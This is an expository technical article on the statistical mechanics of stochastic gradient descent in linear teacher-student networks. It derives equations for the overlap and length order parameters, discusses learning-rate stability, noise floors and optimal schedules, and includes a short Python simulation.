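# Teacher-Student Learning in Linear Networks: The Statistical Mechanics of Stochastic Gradient Descent

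## The teacher, the student and the question physicists asked

The teacher-student setup is a mathematical model of learning in which the theorist knows the correct answer from the start. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and supplies the labels for the training examples. A second network, the student, starts with different weights, and a training rule adjusts them to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Because the theorist knows the teacher's weights, she can calculate how far the student is from the teacher at every moment of training. She couldn't do this with photographs or text, where the rule behind the labels is unknown.

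Physicists from statistical mechanics took up the setup in the late 1980s. This branch of physics derives the bulk behaviour of a gas or a magnet from the behaviour of its many particles. The physicists asked how much a student can learn about the teacher's weights from labelled examples alone, a question that *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks* poses in its plainest form.

Engineers use "teacher" and "student" differently in knowledge distillation. Their teacher is a trained model, usually a large one, and they train a smaller student to copy its outputs. Because that teacher learned from data, it can be wrong about the task. Physicists instead choose the teacher's weights or draw them at random, and they define its noiseless output as correct.

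### A linear teacher and a linear student

A linear network with a single layer computes a weighted sum. Its input x is a list of N random numbers, independent of one another, with mean 0 and variance 1. The teacher has a list of N weights, w*, and its output is

w*·x/√N,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The student has the same form with its own weights w, so its output is w·x/√N. Setting |w*|² = N gives the teacher's weights a typical size of 1 and its output a variance of 1. The label y for an input is the teacher's output, plus, when the theorist wants a noisy problem, a random error with mean 0 and variance σ².

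Training never gives the student access to w* itself, only to pairs of inputs and labels. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes one pair at a time and moves the weights a little way down the gradient of half the squared error on that pair:

w → w + (η/√N) (y − w·x/√N) x.

The learning rate η sets the size of the correction. For linear networks, this rule is also called adaline or least mean squares.

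One step can be worked out by hand with four components. Let the teacher's weights be (1, 1, −1, 1), start the student's weights at zero, and take the input (1, 1, −1, −1). The teacher's weighted sum is 2, and dividing by √4 gives a label of 1, while the student's output is 0. With η = 0.5, the update adds a quarter of the input to the student's weights, which become (0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25). The student's output on this input is now 0.5, so the error has halved. Three of the weights moved towards the teacher's, but the fourth moved away, because the label is a single number and does not determine which weights were wrong.

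### Generalisation error, training error and noise

The generalisation error ε is half the mean squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noiseless output, averaged over new inputs. For independent inputs of variance 1 the average has a simple form,

ε = |w − w*|²/(2N),

so ε is, up to a constant, the squared distance between the two lists of weights. In the four-component example it starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.41 after the single update.

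The training error is half the mean squared difference between the student's outputs and the labels on the training examples. A low training error does not guarantee a low ε. If we repeat the update above with η = 1, the student fits its one example exactly and the training error is 0, but ε is still 0.375.

Label noise separates them further. A student that reproduces noisy labels perfectly has also reproduced the noise, so its weights differ from the teacher's by a corresponding amount. The definition of ε excludes the noise in test labels. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* that including it would only add a constant, which is σ²/2 in the units used here.

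In online learning, or one-pass SGD, every update uses a fresh example and then discards it. The weights at any moment depend only on past examples, so they are statistically independent of the next input. Goldt and colleagues call this assumption crucial to the calculation, since it makes the averages over inputs tractable. It also removes the gap between training and test performance, because the student's error on each new example, measured before the update, is an unbiased estimate of its error on new data.

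Multi-pass learning draws repeatedly from a fixed, finite training set, which is closer to what practitioners do. When an example is drawn again, the weights already depend on it, and this loss of independence makes the mathematics harder.

### Why everything scales with N

The factors of √N keep the typical size of the outputs and the effect of each update roughly constant as the network grows. A sum of N terms with random signs has a typical size of √N, so dividing by √N gives outputs with a typical size near 1, whether N is a hundred or a hundred million. When N is large, x·x is close to N, so each update multiplies the student's error on the example it just used by about 1 − η.

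One update has a much smaller effect on the output for a fresh input, which changes by order 1/√N. The generalisation error changes by order 1/N. A visible difference therefore takes roughly N updates, so training time t is measured as the number of updates divided by N. A student with 1,000 weights reaches t = 5 after 5,000 updates, and a student with a million weights reaches it after five million. Their error curves, plotted against t, nearly coincide.

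We also divide the number of distinct training examples by N to get the load α, the number of examples per weight. Each noiseless label gives one linear equation in the N unknown weights, so ten thousand examples are plenty for a hundred weights but far too few for a million. In online learning, α equals t because each update uses a new example, but in multi-pass learning t keeps growing while α stays fixed.

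Physicists then let N go to infinity with t, α and η fixed, which they call the thermodynamic limit. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, contrast it with the traditional limit in statistics, where the number of samples goes to infinity but the number of parameters stays finite. Almost any reasonable method works in the traditional limit. The problem is harder when the numbers of samples and parameters are comparable, and the scaling preserves this case.

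The symbols below keep these meanings throughout.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | number of input components, and of weights |
| x | an input, with components of variance 1 unless stated |
| w, w* | weights of the student and of the teacher, with w*·w* = N |
| w·x/√N, w*·x/√N | the local fields: weighted input sums of student and teacher, here also their outputs |
| σ² | variance of the label noise |
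| η | learning rate, of order one as N grows |
| γ | step size η/N, the equivalent quantity when the outputs lack the factor 1/√N |
| t | training time: updates divided by N |
| α | load: distinct training examples divided by N |
| ε | generalisation error |
| R | w·w*/N, the student's overlap with the teacher |
| Q | w·w/N, the student's squared length |

R and Q are the order parameters, a physicist's term for the few averages that describe a system of many parts. A gas has too many molecules to follow one by one, but its pressure and temperature obey simple laws. Similarly, the student has N weights, but ε depends on them only through R and Q.

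In the thermodynamic limit, R and Q stop fluctuating randomly from run to run, a property that physicists call self-averaging. An equation for their averages then gives the error curve of a single typical run, with no unknown constants.

### Typical cases and worst cases

Learning theory already had bounds relating training error to generalisation error. They hold whatever rule produced the labels, so they are often very loose. A common version uses the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best function in a class can match labels assigned by coin flips. The better the class can match random labels, the looser the bound. If some network in the class can match them perfectly, a perfect score on the training set is no evidence of learning.

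Abbara, Aubin and colleagues (2019), in *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses*, compared such a bound with the actual teacher-student error for the same networks. They studied classifiers, whose output is +1 or −1, and the student was a typical network among all those that fit the training labels. For the perceptron, which outputs the sign of a weighted sum, the Rademacher complexity stays at its maximum of 1 up to α = 2, because a perceptron can fit random labels perfectly up to that load. The bound is therefore uninformative in this range, although a student trained on a teacher's labels is already improving. Beyond α = 2 the complexity falls, eventually as α^(−1/2).

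The gap widens for the committee machine, in which K perceptrons take a majority vote. At large α the bound again falls as α^(−1/2), while the error of a student learning from a committee machine of the same size falls as K/α. With a hundred times as much data, the bound falls by a factor of 10 and the error by a factor of 100.

The comparison somewhat favors the physicists, because their student has exactly the teacher's architecture and receives noiseless labels. For problems this easy, learning theory also has sharper bounds, which fall almost as fast as 1/α. However, a typical-case calculation gives the actual error at a given load and how it changes during training, which even these bounds do not.

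The average-case method requires strong assumptions. The theorist has to specify the distribution of the inputs and the form of the rule, and Zdeborová and Krzakala concede that traditional statistics aims to assume as little as possible. *Mean-field inference methods for neural networks* (2019) argues in the method's defense that average performance over a class of problems can be a better guide to a typical problem than worst-case performance. Labels produced by a teacher also have structure that random labels lack, but the method cannot by itself establish whether that structure resembles the structure of real data.

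### From 1989 to the revival

The physicists' approach to learning builds on Elizabeth Gardner's work in the late 1980s. Physicists had been applying statistical mechanics to the activity of neurons whose connections were fixed. Gardner applied it to the connections instead, treating the training examples as random but fixed. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013), a review, describes this step as a key conceptual advance. In this approach, the number of misclassified examples is treated as an energy, and the theorist works out the properties of typical connection weights at low energy.

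Zdeborová and Krzakala trace the teacher-student setup to the perceptron, and the early linear studies credit the idea of a teacher to a 1989 paper by Gardner and Derrida. In the same year Hertz, Krogh and Thorbergsson, in *Phase Transitions in Simple Learning*, analysed three versions of a simple learning model and found that, with unconstrained weights, its behaviour changes abruptly where the number of examples equals the number of weights. Györgyi and Tishby, in *Statistical Theory of Learning a Rule* (1989), studied a perceptron that has to infer a rule from noisy examples, and represented the rule by a teacher, which they called a "reference perceptron".

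Most of this work described the network after training. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons* (1990), Krogh and Hertz remarked that this was true of all the research on generalisation they knew of. They chose a linear student and a linear teacher because they could then solve for the error at every moment. Their training rule used the whole example set at once, so it was gradient descent without the stochastic part, and their error measure F is twice ε. They called the model much simpler than most real training problems and valued it for the detail it allowed. Their 1992 paper, *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, extended the analysis to examples with errors in them.

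The theory of online learning developed at the same time. Goldt and colleagues credit Kinzel with discovering that order parameters can describe it, and his 1990 paper with Ruján, on choosing which examples to learn from, dates from this early period. In 1995 Biehl and Schwarze extended the method to networks with a hidden layer, starting with a student of two hidden units and a teacher of one. Saad and Solla followed in the same year with *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, which gives equations for any number of hidden units in either network. They wrote that "the number of examples plays the role of time", so their variable α is t here. They also omit the factor 1/√N from the outputs and compensate by giving the teacher's weight vectors length 1.

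Interest revived around 2017 because engineers were training deep networks with up to a hundred times more parameters than training examples, and these networks generalised well even though the standard bounds suggested that they should not without extra regularisation. In *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) cite six papers from 2016 to 2018 as part of a surge of interest in the physicists' approach. They also prove that the 1995 equations become exact as N grows, for networks with smooth, bounded activation functions.

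The setup is still in use. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) studies a perceptron with binary weights and a teacher of the same kind, a case where the physicists' question has an unusually sharp answer. Exponentially many students fit the data when there are fewer than about 1.245 examples per weight. Above that threshold, typically only a student identical to the teacher does.

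## From many weights to two numbers: deriving and solving the equations

During training, a student with 1,000 weights takes a random path through a 1,000-dimensional space, and the path differs from run to run. The derivation below replaces that path with two differential equations, one for the overlap R and one for the squared length Q. It starts from the update rule, averages each step over one fresh input, and assumes that the number of weights, N, is large.

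In *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons*, Mace and Coolen follow the same steps for networks that output only a sign. They admit that choosing R and Q is at first "no more than intuition-driven guesswork". The choice works if the equations for R and Q contain no other unknown quantity.

### The local fields on a fresh input

Suppose that training has reached some weights w and a new input x arrives. Write λ = w·x/√N for the student's local field and ρ = w*·x/√N for the teacher's. The weights are fixed at this moment, so all the randomness is in x. Its components have mean 0, and therefore both fields do too. The components are also independent with variance 1, so the average of x_i x_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. Almost every term in the double sums vanishes, which leaves

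⟨λ²⟩ = w·w/N = Q,

⟨ρ²⟩ = w*·w*/N = 1,

⟨λρ⟩ = w·w*/N = R,

where the angle brackets mean an average over new inputs. The order parameters are thus the variance of the student's output and its covariance with the teacher's.

If the components of x are Gaussian, the two fields are jointly Gaussian at any N, meaning that each field and any weighted sum of the two follow a bell curve. For other inputs, such as components of +1 or −1, the central limit theorem gives the same result when N is large, as long as a few weights don't dominate the sum. Mace and Coolen's simplest counterexample is a student with a single nonzero weight, whose field copies one input component. Apart from such cases, Q and R determine the whole joint distribution of the fields, because variances and covariance fully specify a Gaussian distribution with zero means.

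The generalisation error follows in one line:

ε = ½⟨(ρ − λ)²⟩ = ½(1 − 2R + Q).

A blank student, with w = 0, has R = Q = 0 and ε = ½. A perfect student has R = Q = 1 and ε = 0. A student with R = 1 and Q = 2 has ε = ½, the same error as the blank student, even though its overlap R equals the perfect student's. Its weights are the teacher's plus an equally long perpendicular component, which causes the error.

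### What one update does

Let δ be the student's error on the new example, that is, the label minus the student's output. It equals ρ − λ plus the label noise, and the update is

w → w + (η/√N) δ x.

To get the change in R, multiply both sides by w* and divide by N:

R → R + (η/N) δρ.

To get the change in Q, take the squared length of both sides and divide by N:

Q → Q + (2η/N) δλ + (η²/N) δ² (x·x/N).

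The last factor, x·x/N, is close to 1 when N is large.

We must keep the term in η² here, although ordinary calculus would drop it because the square of a small step is negligible. Each weight moves by only about 1/√N, but there are N of them, so the whole step has a length of about η|δ|, which does not shrink as N grows. The step is also almost perpendicular to w, since a random input has almost no component along any given direction. This makes the linear term about as small as the quadratic one, and both change Q by order 1/N. *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning* (2026), which applies the method to choosing training examples, gives the same reason for keeping the quadratic term.

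Without the η² term, the equations predict that a student starting at w = 0 with η = 1 will have 0.25% of its initial error left after 3N noiseless examples. The correct figure is about 5%, twenty times larger.

### From single steps to equations of motion

The change from any one update is random. But over 20 updates with N = 1,000, t advances by only 0.02, and R and Q barely change while the student is trained on 20 independent inputs. Mace and Coolen use this by first letting N go to infinity, so that R and Q stay constant during a block of updates, and then letting the block grow, so that the sum over its updates becomes an average over inputs. Part of this argument treats the local fields as if the weights did not change within the block, an assumption they call "not entirely satisfactory". They report that a more careful calculation gives the same equations.

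The averages come straight from the variances and the covariance above. The label noise has mean 0 and is independent of the input, so it drops out of everything except δ²:

⟨δρ⟩ = 1 − R,

⟨δλ⟩ = R − Q,

⟨δ²⟩ = 1 − 2R + Q + σ².

One update advances t by 1/N, which cancels the 1/N in front of every change. The equations of motion are therefore

dR/dt = η(1 − R),

dQ/dt = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 − 2R + Q + σ²).

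Neither N nor any individual weight appears in them. The equation for R does not contain Q either, so it can be solved alone. With R₀ as the starting overlap,

R(t) = 1 − (1 − R₀) e^(−ηt).

The overlap with the teacher approaches 1 at a rate set by η, regardless of the label noise. The noise pushes the weights in random directions, which on average doesn't change the overlap. These pushes do lengthen w, which is why σ² appears in the equation for Q.

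### One equation for the error

Because ε = ½(1 − 2R + Q), its rate of change is −dR/dt + ½ dQ/dt. Substituting the two equations and collecting terms gives

dε/dt = −2ηε + η²ε + η²σ²/2 = −η(2 − η)ε + η²σ²/2.

The term −2ηε pulls the student towards the teacher. On its own, it describes gradient descent in infinitesimally small steps on the average error over all possible inputs. *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks* (2026) likewise interprets the terms linear in η as gradient flow and the η² term as the noise of SGD in the corresponding equations for more complicated students.

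The term η²ε is the overshoot from correcting on one example, which moved the fourth weight the wrong way in the four-component example. Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, split the change in each weight into a "gradient signal", which depends on that weight's own error, and a "gradient noise", which comes from the errors in all the others. With 1,000 weights, the noise in a single update is typically about √1,000, or 32, times the signal. The signal keeps the same sign, so its sum grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the noise changes sign at random, so its sum grows only as the square root of that number. The two sums become comparable after about N updates, which is the time scale the equations describe.

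The remaining term, η²σ²/2, comes from the label noise that each update adds to the weights. It does not depend on ε, so it does not shrink as the student approaches the teacher.

To solve the equation, find the value of ε at which its right-hand side vanishes. This is ε∞ = ησ²/(2(2 − η)), the noise floor that a later section examines. The distance from it decays exponentially when η lies between 0 and 2:

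ε(t) = ε∞ + (ε₀ − ε∞) e^(−η(2 − η)t),

where ε₀ is the starting error. The squared length then follows from Q = 2ε − 1 + 2R, so the problem is solved completely.

The factor η(2 − η) can also be derived geometrically, which checks the algebra. Without label noise, each update multiplies the component along x of the vector from the student's weights to the teacher's by 1 − η and leaves the other components unchanged. *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning for Ensemble Teachers* illustrates how the student matches the teacher along x when η = 1, falls short when η is below 1, and overshoots when η is above 1. The component along a random direction holds, on average, a fraction 1/N of the squared distance. Multiplying the component by 1 − η multiplies its square by (1 − η)², which removes a fraction 1 − (1 − η)² = η(2 − η) of its contribution. Each update therefore removes, on average, a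 fraction η(2 − η)/N of the error, and N updates per unit of t give the exponential above.

### A student with 1,000 weights

Take N = 1,000, start the student at w = 0, and train it on 3,000 noiseless examples, so that t runs from 0 to 3. The formulas reduce to

R = 1 − e^(−ηt),

ε = ½ e^(−η(2 − η)t),

Q = 1 − 2e^(−ηt) + e^(−η(2 − η)t).

At η = 1, the first example raises both R and Q by 0.001 on average, so the error falls from 0.5 to 0.4995. The table shows the same student later in training, along with a second one trained at half the learning rate.

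| Examples | R (η = 1) | Q (η = 1) | ε (η = 1) | R (η = 0.5) | Q (η = 0.5) | ε (η = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.184 | 0.393 | 0.259 | 0.236 |
| 2,000 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.068 | 0.632 | 0.487 | 0.112 |
| 3,000 | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.025 | 0.777 | 0.659 | 0.053 |

After 3,000 examples, the error has fallen to e^(−3), or about 5%, of its starting value when η = 1, and to e^(−2.25), or about 10.5%, when η = 0.5. Halving the learning rate reduces the decay rate by only a quarter, from 1 to 0.75 per unit of t, because smaller steps also overshoot less.

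These figures assume an infinite N, but for a linear student the average error is also known exactly at any finite size. Werfel and colleagues calculated it for Gaussian inputs. In the notation used here, each noiseless update multiplies the average error by

1 − 2η/N + η²(N + 2)/N².

Valeyre (2026), in *Critical step size of stochastic gradient descent for a linear neuron*, derives the same factor and adds label noise. For N = 1,000, raising the factor to the power 3,000 gives 5.00% at η = 1, compared with 4.98% from the infinite-N formula. At η = 0.5, the values are 10.55% and 10.54%. The 2 added to N in the factor appears because x·x fluctuates around N. Valeyre shows that it disappears when every input component is +1 or −1, since x·x is then exactly N.

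### Direction and length

R depends on both the length of the student's weight vector w and how well it points towards w*. Dividing R by √Q removes the effect of length and gives the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. √Q is the student's length relative to the teacher's.

The students' weight vectors at the two learning rates in the table differ much more in length than in direction. After 1,000 examples, the cosine is 0.80 at η = 1 and 0.77 at η = 0.5, but the lengths are 0.80 and 0.51. After 3,000 examples, the angles are about 13 and 17 degrees, and the lengths are 0.97 and 0.81. The slower student's direction is nearly as good, and a good part of its extra error comes from outputs that are too small. Increasing the length of its final weight vector by 18% would cut its error from 0.053 to 0.042 with no new examples. Rescaling would not help the student at η = 1, because the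 best scaling factor is R/Q and its R and Q are equal throughout.

Mace and Coolen also switch to length and direction, but for a different reason. Their student outputs only a sign, which does not depend on the length of w, so the angle alone determines its error. A linear student's error depends on both length and direction. If it points exactly along the teacher but has half the correct length, its error is still ε = 0.125, a quarter of the blank student's.

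A second decomposition shows where the overshoot goes. The error can be written as

ε = ½(1 − R)² + ½(Q − R²).

Here 1 − R is the shortfall along the teacher's direction, and Q − R² is the squared length, per weight, of the part of w at right angles to the teacher. The equations of motion give

d(1 − R)²/dt = −2η(1 − R)²,

d(Q − R²)/dt = −2η(Q − R²) + η²(2ε + σ²).

Both parts decay at the rate 2η, but the overshoot and the label noise add only to the sideways part, because only one of the 1,000 directions in the space points along the teacher. After 3,000 examples, the sideways part makes up 95% of the remaining error at η = 1. At η = 0.5, it makes up only 53%, because the student has not yet finished moving in the teacher's direction.

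The error also depends on the student's initial weights. Hara and Okada, in *Ensemble learning of linear perceptrons; Online learning theory*, start their students from random weights with the same length as the teacher's, so that R = 0 and Q = 1. They train at η = 1, where the noise-free equation for Q simplifies to dQ/dt = 1 − Q. The length therefore never changes, and the students learn only by rotating. Their error is e^(−t), twice that of a student that starts from zero, because random weights start further from the teacher's than zero weights do. At this learning rate, with N = 1,000, the student needs about 700 extra examples to make up the difference.

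### Why the equations close

The equations are useful because they are closed, meaning that the rates of change of R and Q depend only on R and Q. For a linear student, the products δρ, δλ and δ² contain the local fields to at most the second power, so their averages require only the fields' variances and covariances, which are the order parameters. This holds even if the fields are not Gaussian.

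Nonlinear students require the Gaussian assumption because their updates involve averages of more complicated functions. If the fields are Gaussian, those averages still depend only on Q and R, so the method applies well beyond the linear case. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (Mignacco and Mori, 2025) uses it for a broad family of training problems. In that framework, the per-example loss depends on the large weight vectors only through the local fields and the order parameters, and any extra trainable parameters are few enough to track individually.

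For the equations to close in terms of R and Q, the input components must also have equal variances. If some components of x varied more than others, the covariance of the fields would be a weighted sum over components, no longer equal to R. A later section treats that case by tracking each direction separately.

Practitioners most often violate the condition that w and x are independent, which holds only while every example is new. Suppose a student is trained on the same noiseless example twice in a row at η = 1. The first update makes its output on that example correct, so δ is essentially 0 the second time and the weights don't change. The equations would still predict an average δ² of 2ε and a further fall in the error.

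With a fixed training set, the discrepancy builds up. Suppose the student in the worked example goes through only 500 distinct examples six times, again making 3,000 updates. Its weights start at zero and each update adds a multiple of a training input, so they remain combinations of 500 vectors in a 1,000-dimensional space. Such combinations can capture about half of the teacher's squared length, so the error cannot fall much below 0.25, ten times the 0.025 that the online formula gives at η = 1.

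Sollich and Barber's *Online learning from finite training sets* shows why the equations do not close when the student draws its inputs from a fixed set. The average update of R then involves a new quantity, w·Aw*/N, where A is the correlation matrix of the training inputs. The update of that quantity involves A², the next involves A³, and so on without end. With an unlimited supply of fresh inputs, the correlations between different components average out, so A is proportional to the identity matrix and every quantity in the series reduces to a multiple of R.

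### Checking the result by simulation

The whole calculation can be tested in a few lines of Python:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
N, eta, sigma = 1000, 1.0, 0.0
teacher = rng.standard_normal(N)
teacher *= np.sqrt(N / (teacher @ teacher))   # squared length N
w = np.zeros(N)
for step in range(1, 3 * N + 1):
    x = rng.standard_normal(N)                # a fresh input every time
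    y = teacher @ x / np.sqrt(N) + sigma * rng.standard_normal()
    w += eta / np.sqrt(N) * (y - w @ x / np.sqrt(N)) * x
    if step % N == 0:
        R, Q = w @ teacher / N, w @ w / N
        print(step, R, Q, (1 - 2 * R + Q) / 2)
```

The three printed lines should be close to the table's rows for 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 examples, but they will not match exactly because a single run of this size fluctuates. At η = 1, about two runs in three should end with an error between 0.023 and 0.027. Raising N to 10,000 reduces the scatter to about a third of its size.

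The program computes ε from R and Q, so it tests the equations of motion but assumes the formula for the error. Measuring the error directly tests that formula too. Miyoshi and Okada did this in their simulations with N = 2,000, averaging the squared error over 10,000 random inputs at each time step. Hara and Okada also compared their error curves with simulations and found agreement. A direct measurement will show that the formula fails when x is drawn from a stored list of 500 inputs instead of being generated anew at each step.

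Two sign errors in the literature can confuse readers comparing formulas. Goldt and colleagues' general equations for two-layer networks reduce to the pair above when each network has one linear hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 1, except that the terms linear in η have the wrong sign for the error as they define it. Miyoshi and Okada's solution for the squared length also has a wrong sign in one coefficient, which is easy to spot because the formula does not give the starting length at t = 0.

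## Choosing the learning rate: speed, stability and the noise floor

For a linear student whose inputs have equal variances, the effect of the learning rate can be read off the error equation derived above:

dε/dt = −η(2 − η)ε + η²σ²/2.

Raising η speeds up the decay in the first term only up to η = 1, but it always increases the noise term, so values above 1 have no advantage in this model.

### Why the limit is 2

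Without label noise, the error decays exponentially at rate η(2 − η), which is positive only when η is between 0 and 2. The decay is fastest at η = 1, and the rate is symmetric around that value, so η = 0.5 and η = 1.5 both give a rate of 0.75.

The geometry of a single update explains both numbers. Each update multiplies the student's error on the current example by 1 − η. At η = 1 the update removes that error entirely and, as Miyoshi and Okada put it, the student has used up the information in the input. At η = 2 the error changes sign but keeps its size, and the student ends up no closer to the teacher. Above 2, every update moves the student farther away.

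The four-component example shows this. With η = 2, the blank student's weights become (1, 1, −1, −1) after one update. Three of them now equal the teacher's, but the fourth is wrong by 2. The output is 2 instead of the label's 1, and ε is still 0.5. With η = 3, ε rises to 0.875.

With label noise, the error at η = 2 grows steadily instead of staying constant. The error equation reduces to dε/dt = 2σ², so with σ² = 0.1 the error rises by 0.2 for every N examples.

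The limit comes from the randomness of individual examples. Gradient descent on the average error over all inputs would multiply the vector from teacher to student by 1 − η/N at each step and remain stable up to η = 2N. A student with 1,000 weights that trains on one example at a time therefore needs steps a thousand times smaller to remain stable. The limit changes when the input variances are unequal, as a later section explains.

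### The noise floor

With noisy labels and a constant η, the error settles at the noise floor found earlier:

ε∞ = ησ²/(4 − 2η).

At the noise floor, the weights keep moving, but each update adds as much error on average as it removes. The table gives the floor for σ² = 0.1. Its last column shows how many examples a blank student with 1,000 weights needs to come within 10% of the floor.

| η | Decay rate η(2 − η) | Noise floor | Examples needed |
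|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.15 | 4,200 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.0167 | 7,600 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.0026 | 39,700 |

Learning rates of 1.5 and 0.5 give equally fast decay, but the noise floor at 1.5 is nine times higher. Lowering the rate from 1 to 0.5 is worthwhile because it reduces the floor by two thirds and the decay rate by only a quarter. Further reductions slow training more for the same proportional drop in the floor. For small η, the floor is about ησ²/4 and the decay rate about 2η, so halving the floor doubles the training time.

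Two published calculations agree with the formula. Miyoshi and Okada's result for the student's final length gives the same floor when a single correct teacher with noisy labels replaces their several teachers. Goldt and colleagues calculated the floor for linear students with K hidden units whose outgoing weights are all fixed at 1. Their formula is the one above with Kη in place of η, because every unit gets the same update and the sum of the units' weights therefore moves K times as far. The extra units raise the floor without letting a linear student represent any new function.

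### Lowering the learning rate during training

A constant learning rate is a compromise, because a high rate is best early in training and a low one is best late. To find the best rate at a given moment, write the error equation as a quadratic in η,

dε/dt = −2ηε + η²(ε + σ²/2),

and set its derivative with respect to η to zero. The error falls fastest when

η = 2ε/(2ε + σ²).

The denominator is the student's mean squared error on a fresh noisy label, and 2ε is the part caused by errors in the student's weights. The best learning rate is therefore the fraction of the squared error that training can still correct. Without noise, this rate is always 1. With σ² = 0.1, it starts at 0.91 for a blank student, falls to 0.5 when ε reaches 0.05, and is 0.09 when ε is 0.005.

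Under this schedule the equation becomes dε/dt = −2ε²/(2ε + σ²), which has the solution

t = ln(ε₀/ε) + (σ²/2)(1/ε − 1/ε₀).

The logarithm dominates early, when the error decays almost exponentially. Later the 1/ε term dominates, so ε approaches σ²/(2t) and η approaches 1/t. The step size η/N is then one divided by the number of examples so far, which is also the weight of the newest item in a running average.

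The next table compares the schedule with the best constant rate for each training time, again for a blank student and σ² = 0.1.

| Training time t | Best constant η | ε with that rate | ε with the schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.0278 | 0.0242 |
| 20 | 0.17 | 0.0056 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.042 | 0.0012 | 0.00054 |

The schedule's advantage grows with the length of training. At t = 100, its error is less than half that of the best constant rate and only about 6% above that of a least-squares fit to all the examples at once. For large N, the least-squares error is σ²/(2(t − 1)).

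The formula requires ε and σ², which are usually unknown outside the teacher-student setup. A simpler rule is to set η = c/t late in training, for some constant c. Choosing c too small, which lowers the rate too fast, is a much worse mistake than choosing it too large. If c is above 1/2, the error approaches c²σ²/((4c − 2)t), so choosing c = 2 instead of the ideal 1 raises the error by 33%. If c is below 1/2, the error falls only as t^(−2c), which for c = 1/4 is 1/√t.

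Schedules can matter even more for students that output only a sign. Mace and Coolen report that the error of the classical perceptron rule, which changes the weights only after a mistake, falls as t^(−1/3) at any constant learning rate and as 4/(πt) with an optimised schedule. At t = 1,000, these formulas give misclassification rates of about 2.8% and 0.13%.

### Greedy schedules and optimal control

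The schedule above is greedy, since it makes the error fall as fast as possible at each moment and ignores what comes later. For the linear student, it is also the best schedule for the whole run. If another schedule started from the same error and later reached a lower one, its error curve would have to cross the greedy curve from above. At the crossing both students have the same ε, and no learning rate reduces that error faster than the greedy one, so the other curve cannot get below it.

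This argument relies on ε alone determining how fast the error can fall from then on. R and Q both change during training, but they enter the error equation only through ε. When the error depends on several quantities with separate dynamics, two students with the same current error can later improve at very different rates.

Suppose the inputs vary strongly in some directions and weakly in others. The student learns the strong directions quickly, and most of the noise accumulates there. The weak directions need a long period at a high learning rate η. A greedy schedule lowers η as soon as the noise in the strong directions outweighs the current progress. It can be better to keep η high for the weak directions and remove the noise in a short final phase. The best time to start that phase depends on when training will end, which a greedy schedule ignores.

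*Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws* (Bordelon and Mori, 2026) derives the best schedules for a linear student of this kind. In its model, the variance of the inputs along the k-th direction falls as k^(−b), and that direction's share of a blank student's error falls as k^(−a). If b is smaller than a, the best learning rate declines smoothly to zero over the run and is smaller overall when the planned run is longer. If b is larger than a, the best schedule stays at the highest stable rate for most of the run and then drops. This final drop takes up a smaller fraction of longer runs.

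They compared these schedules with the best constant learning rate and the best schedule that falls as a power of time. Both alternatives gave the same, slower improvement. In an example with b larger than a, the error above the noise level fell as T^(−1/2) under the optimal schedule and as T^(−1/3) under the alternatives, where T is the number of updates. Ten times as many updates therefore cut this error by a factor of 3.2 instead of 2.2. In an example with b smaller than a, the error fell as T^(−0.71) instead of T^(−0.56).

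For problems with several order parameters, Mignacco and Mori turn to optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system towards a goal. The order parameters are the state of the system, the learning rate or another training setting is the control, and the goal is a low error at the end of training. One of their two methods uses Pontryagin's maximum principle and proceeds in rounds:

1. Solve the equations of motion forward in time with a trial schedule.
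2. Solve a second set of equations backward from the end of training. These give each order parameter a weight at each moment, which measures how much a small change in it at that moment would change the final error.
3. At each moment, find the setting that minimises the weighted sum of the order parameters' rates of change, and move the schedule part of the way towards it.

The schedule usually settles after a few hundred to a few thousand rounds. The same minimisation gives a greedy schedule if the weights measure the effect on the current error instead of the final one. With a single state variable, the only weight is a positive factor that does not change the best η, so the two schedules are the same.

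Mignacco and Mori applied the method to a classifier that has to learn to ignore half of its inputs. Half of the training examples were easy, with the irrelevant inputs set to zero, and the other half were hard, with irrelevant inputs of variance 2. Training ran until t = 12. When the method optimised both the order of the examples and the learning rate, the easy examples came first. The learning rate rose at the start, declined gradually, and dropped sharply when the hard examples began. The final error was substantially lower than with any constant rate. In the scalar model, by contrast, the best learning rate never rises, because ε never rises.

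The best schedule also depends on the goal. *Optimal Learning Rate Schedule for Balancing Effort and Performance* (Njaradi, Latham and colleagues, 2026) maximises performance over the whole run minus a penalty proportional to the square of the learning rate. It assumes infinitesimal steps without gradient noise, so there is no noise floor. The best rate still falls during training, in proportion to the square root of the performance yet to be gained, because fast learning is most useful when more time remains to benefit from it.

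### Averaging over mini-batches

Practitioners usually average the corrections from a batch of B examples before changing the weights. Averaging leaves the mean correction unchanged, so the term −2ηε stays the same. The random parts of the corrections are nearly perpendicular to one another when B is much smaller than N, so their squared lengths add up. There are B of them, and the averaging divides each squared length by B², which leaves a factor of 1/B:

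dε/dt = −2ηε + (η²/B)(ε + σ²/2).

Here t still counts updates divided by N. The stability limit rises to η = 2B, and the noise floor becomes ησ²/(4B − 2η).

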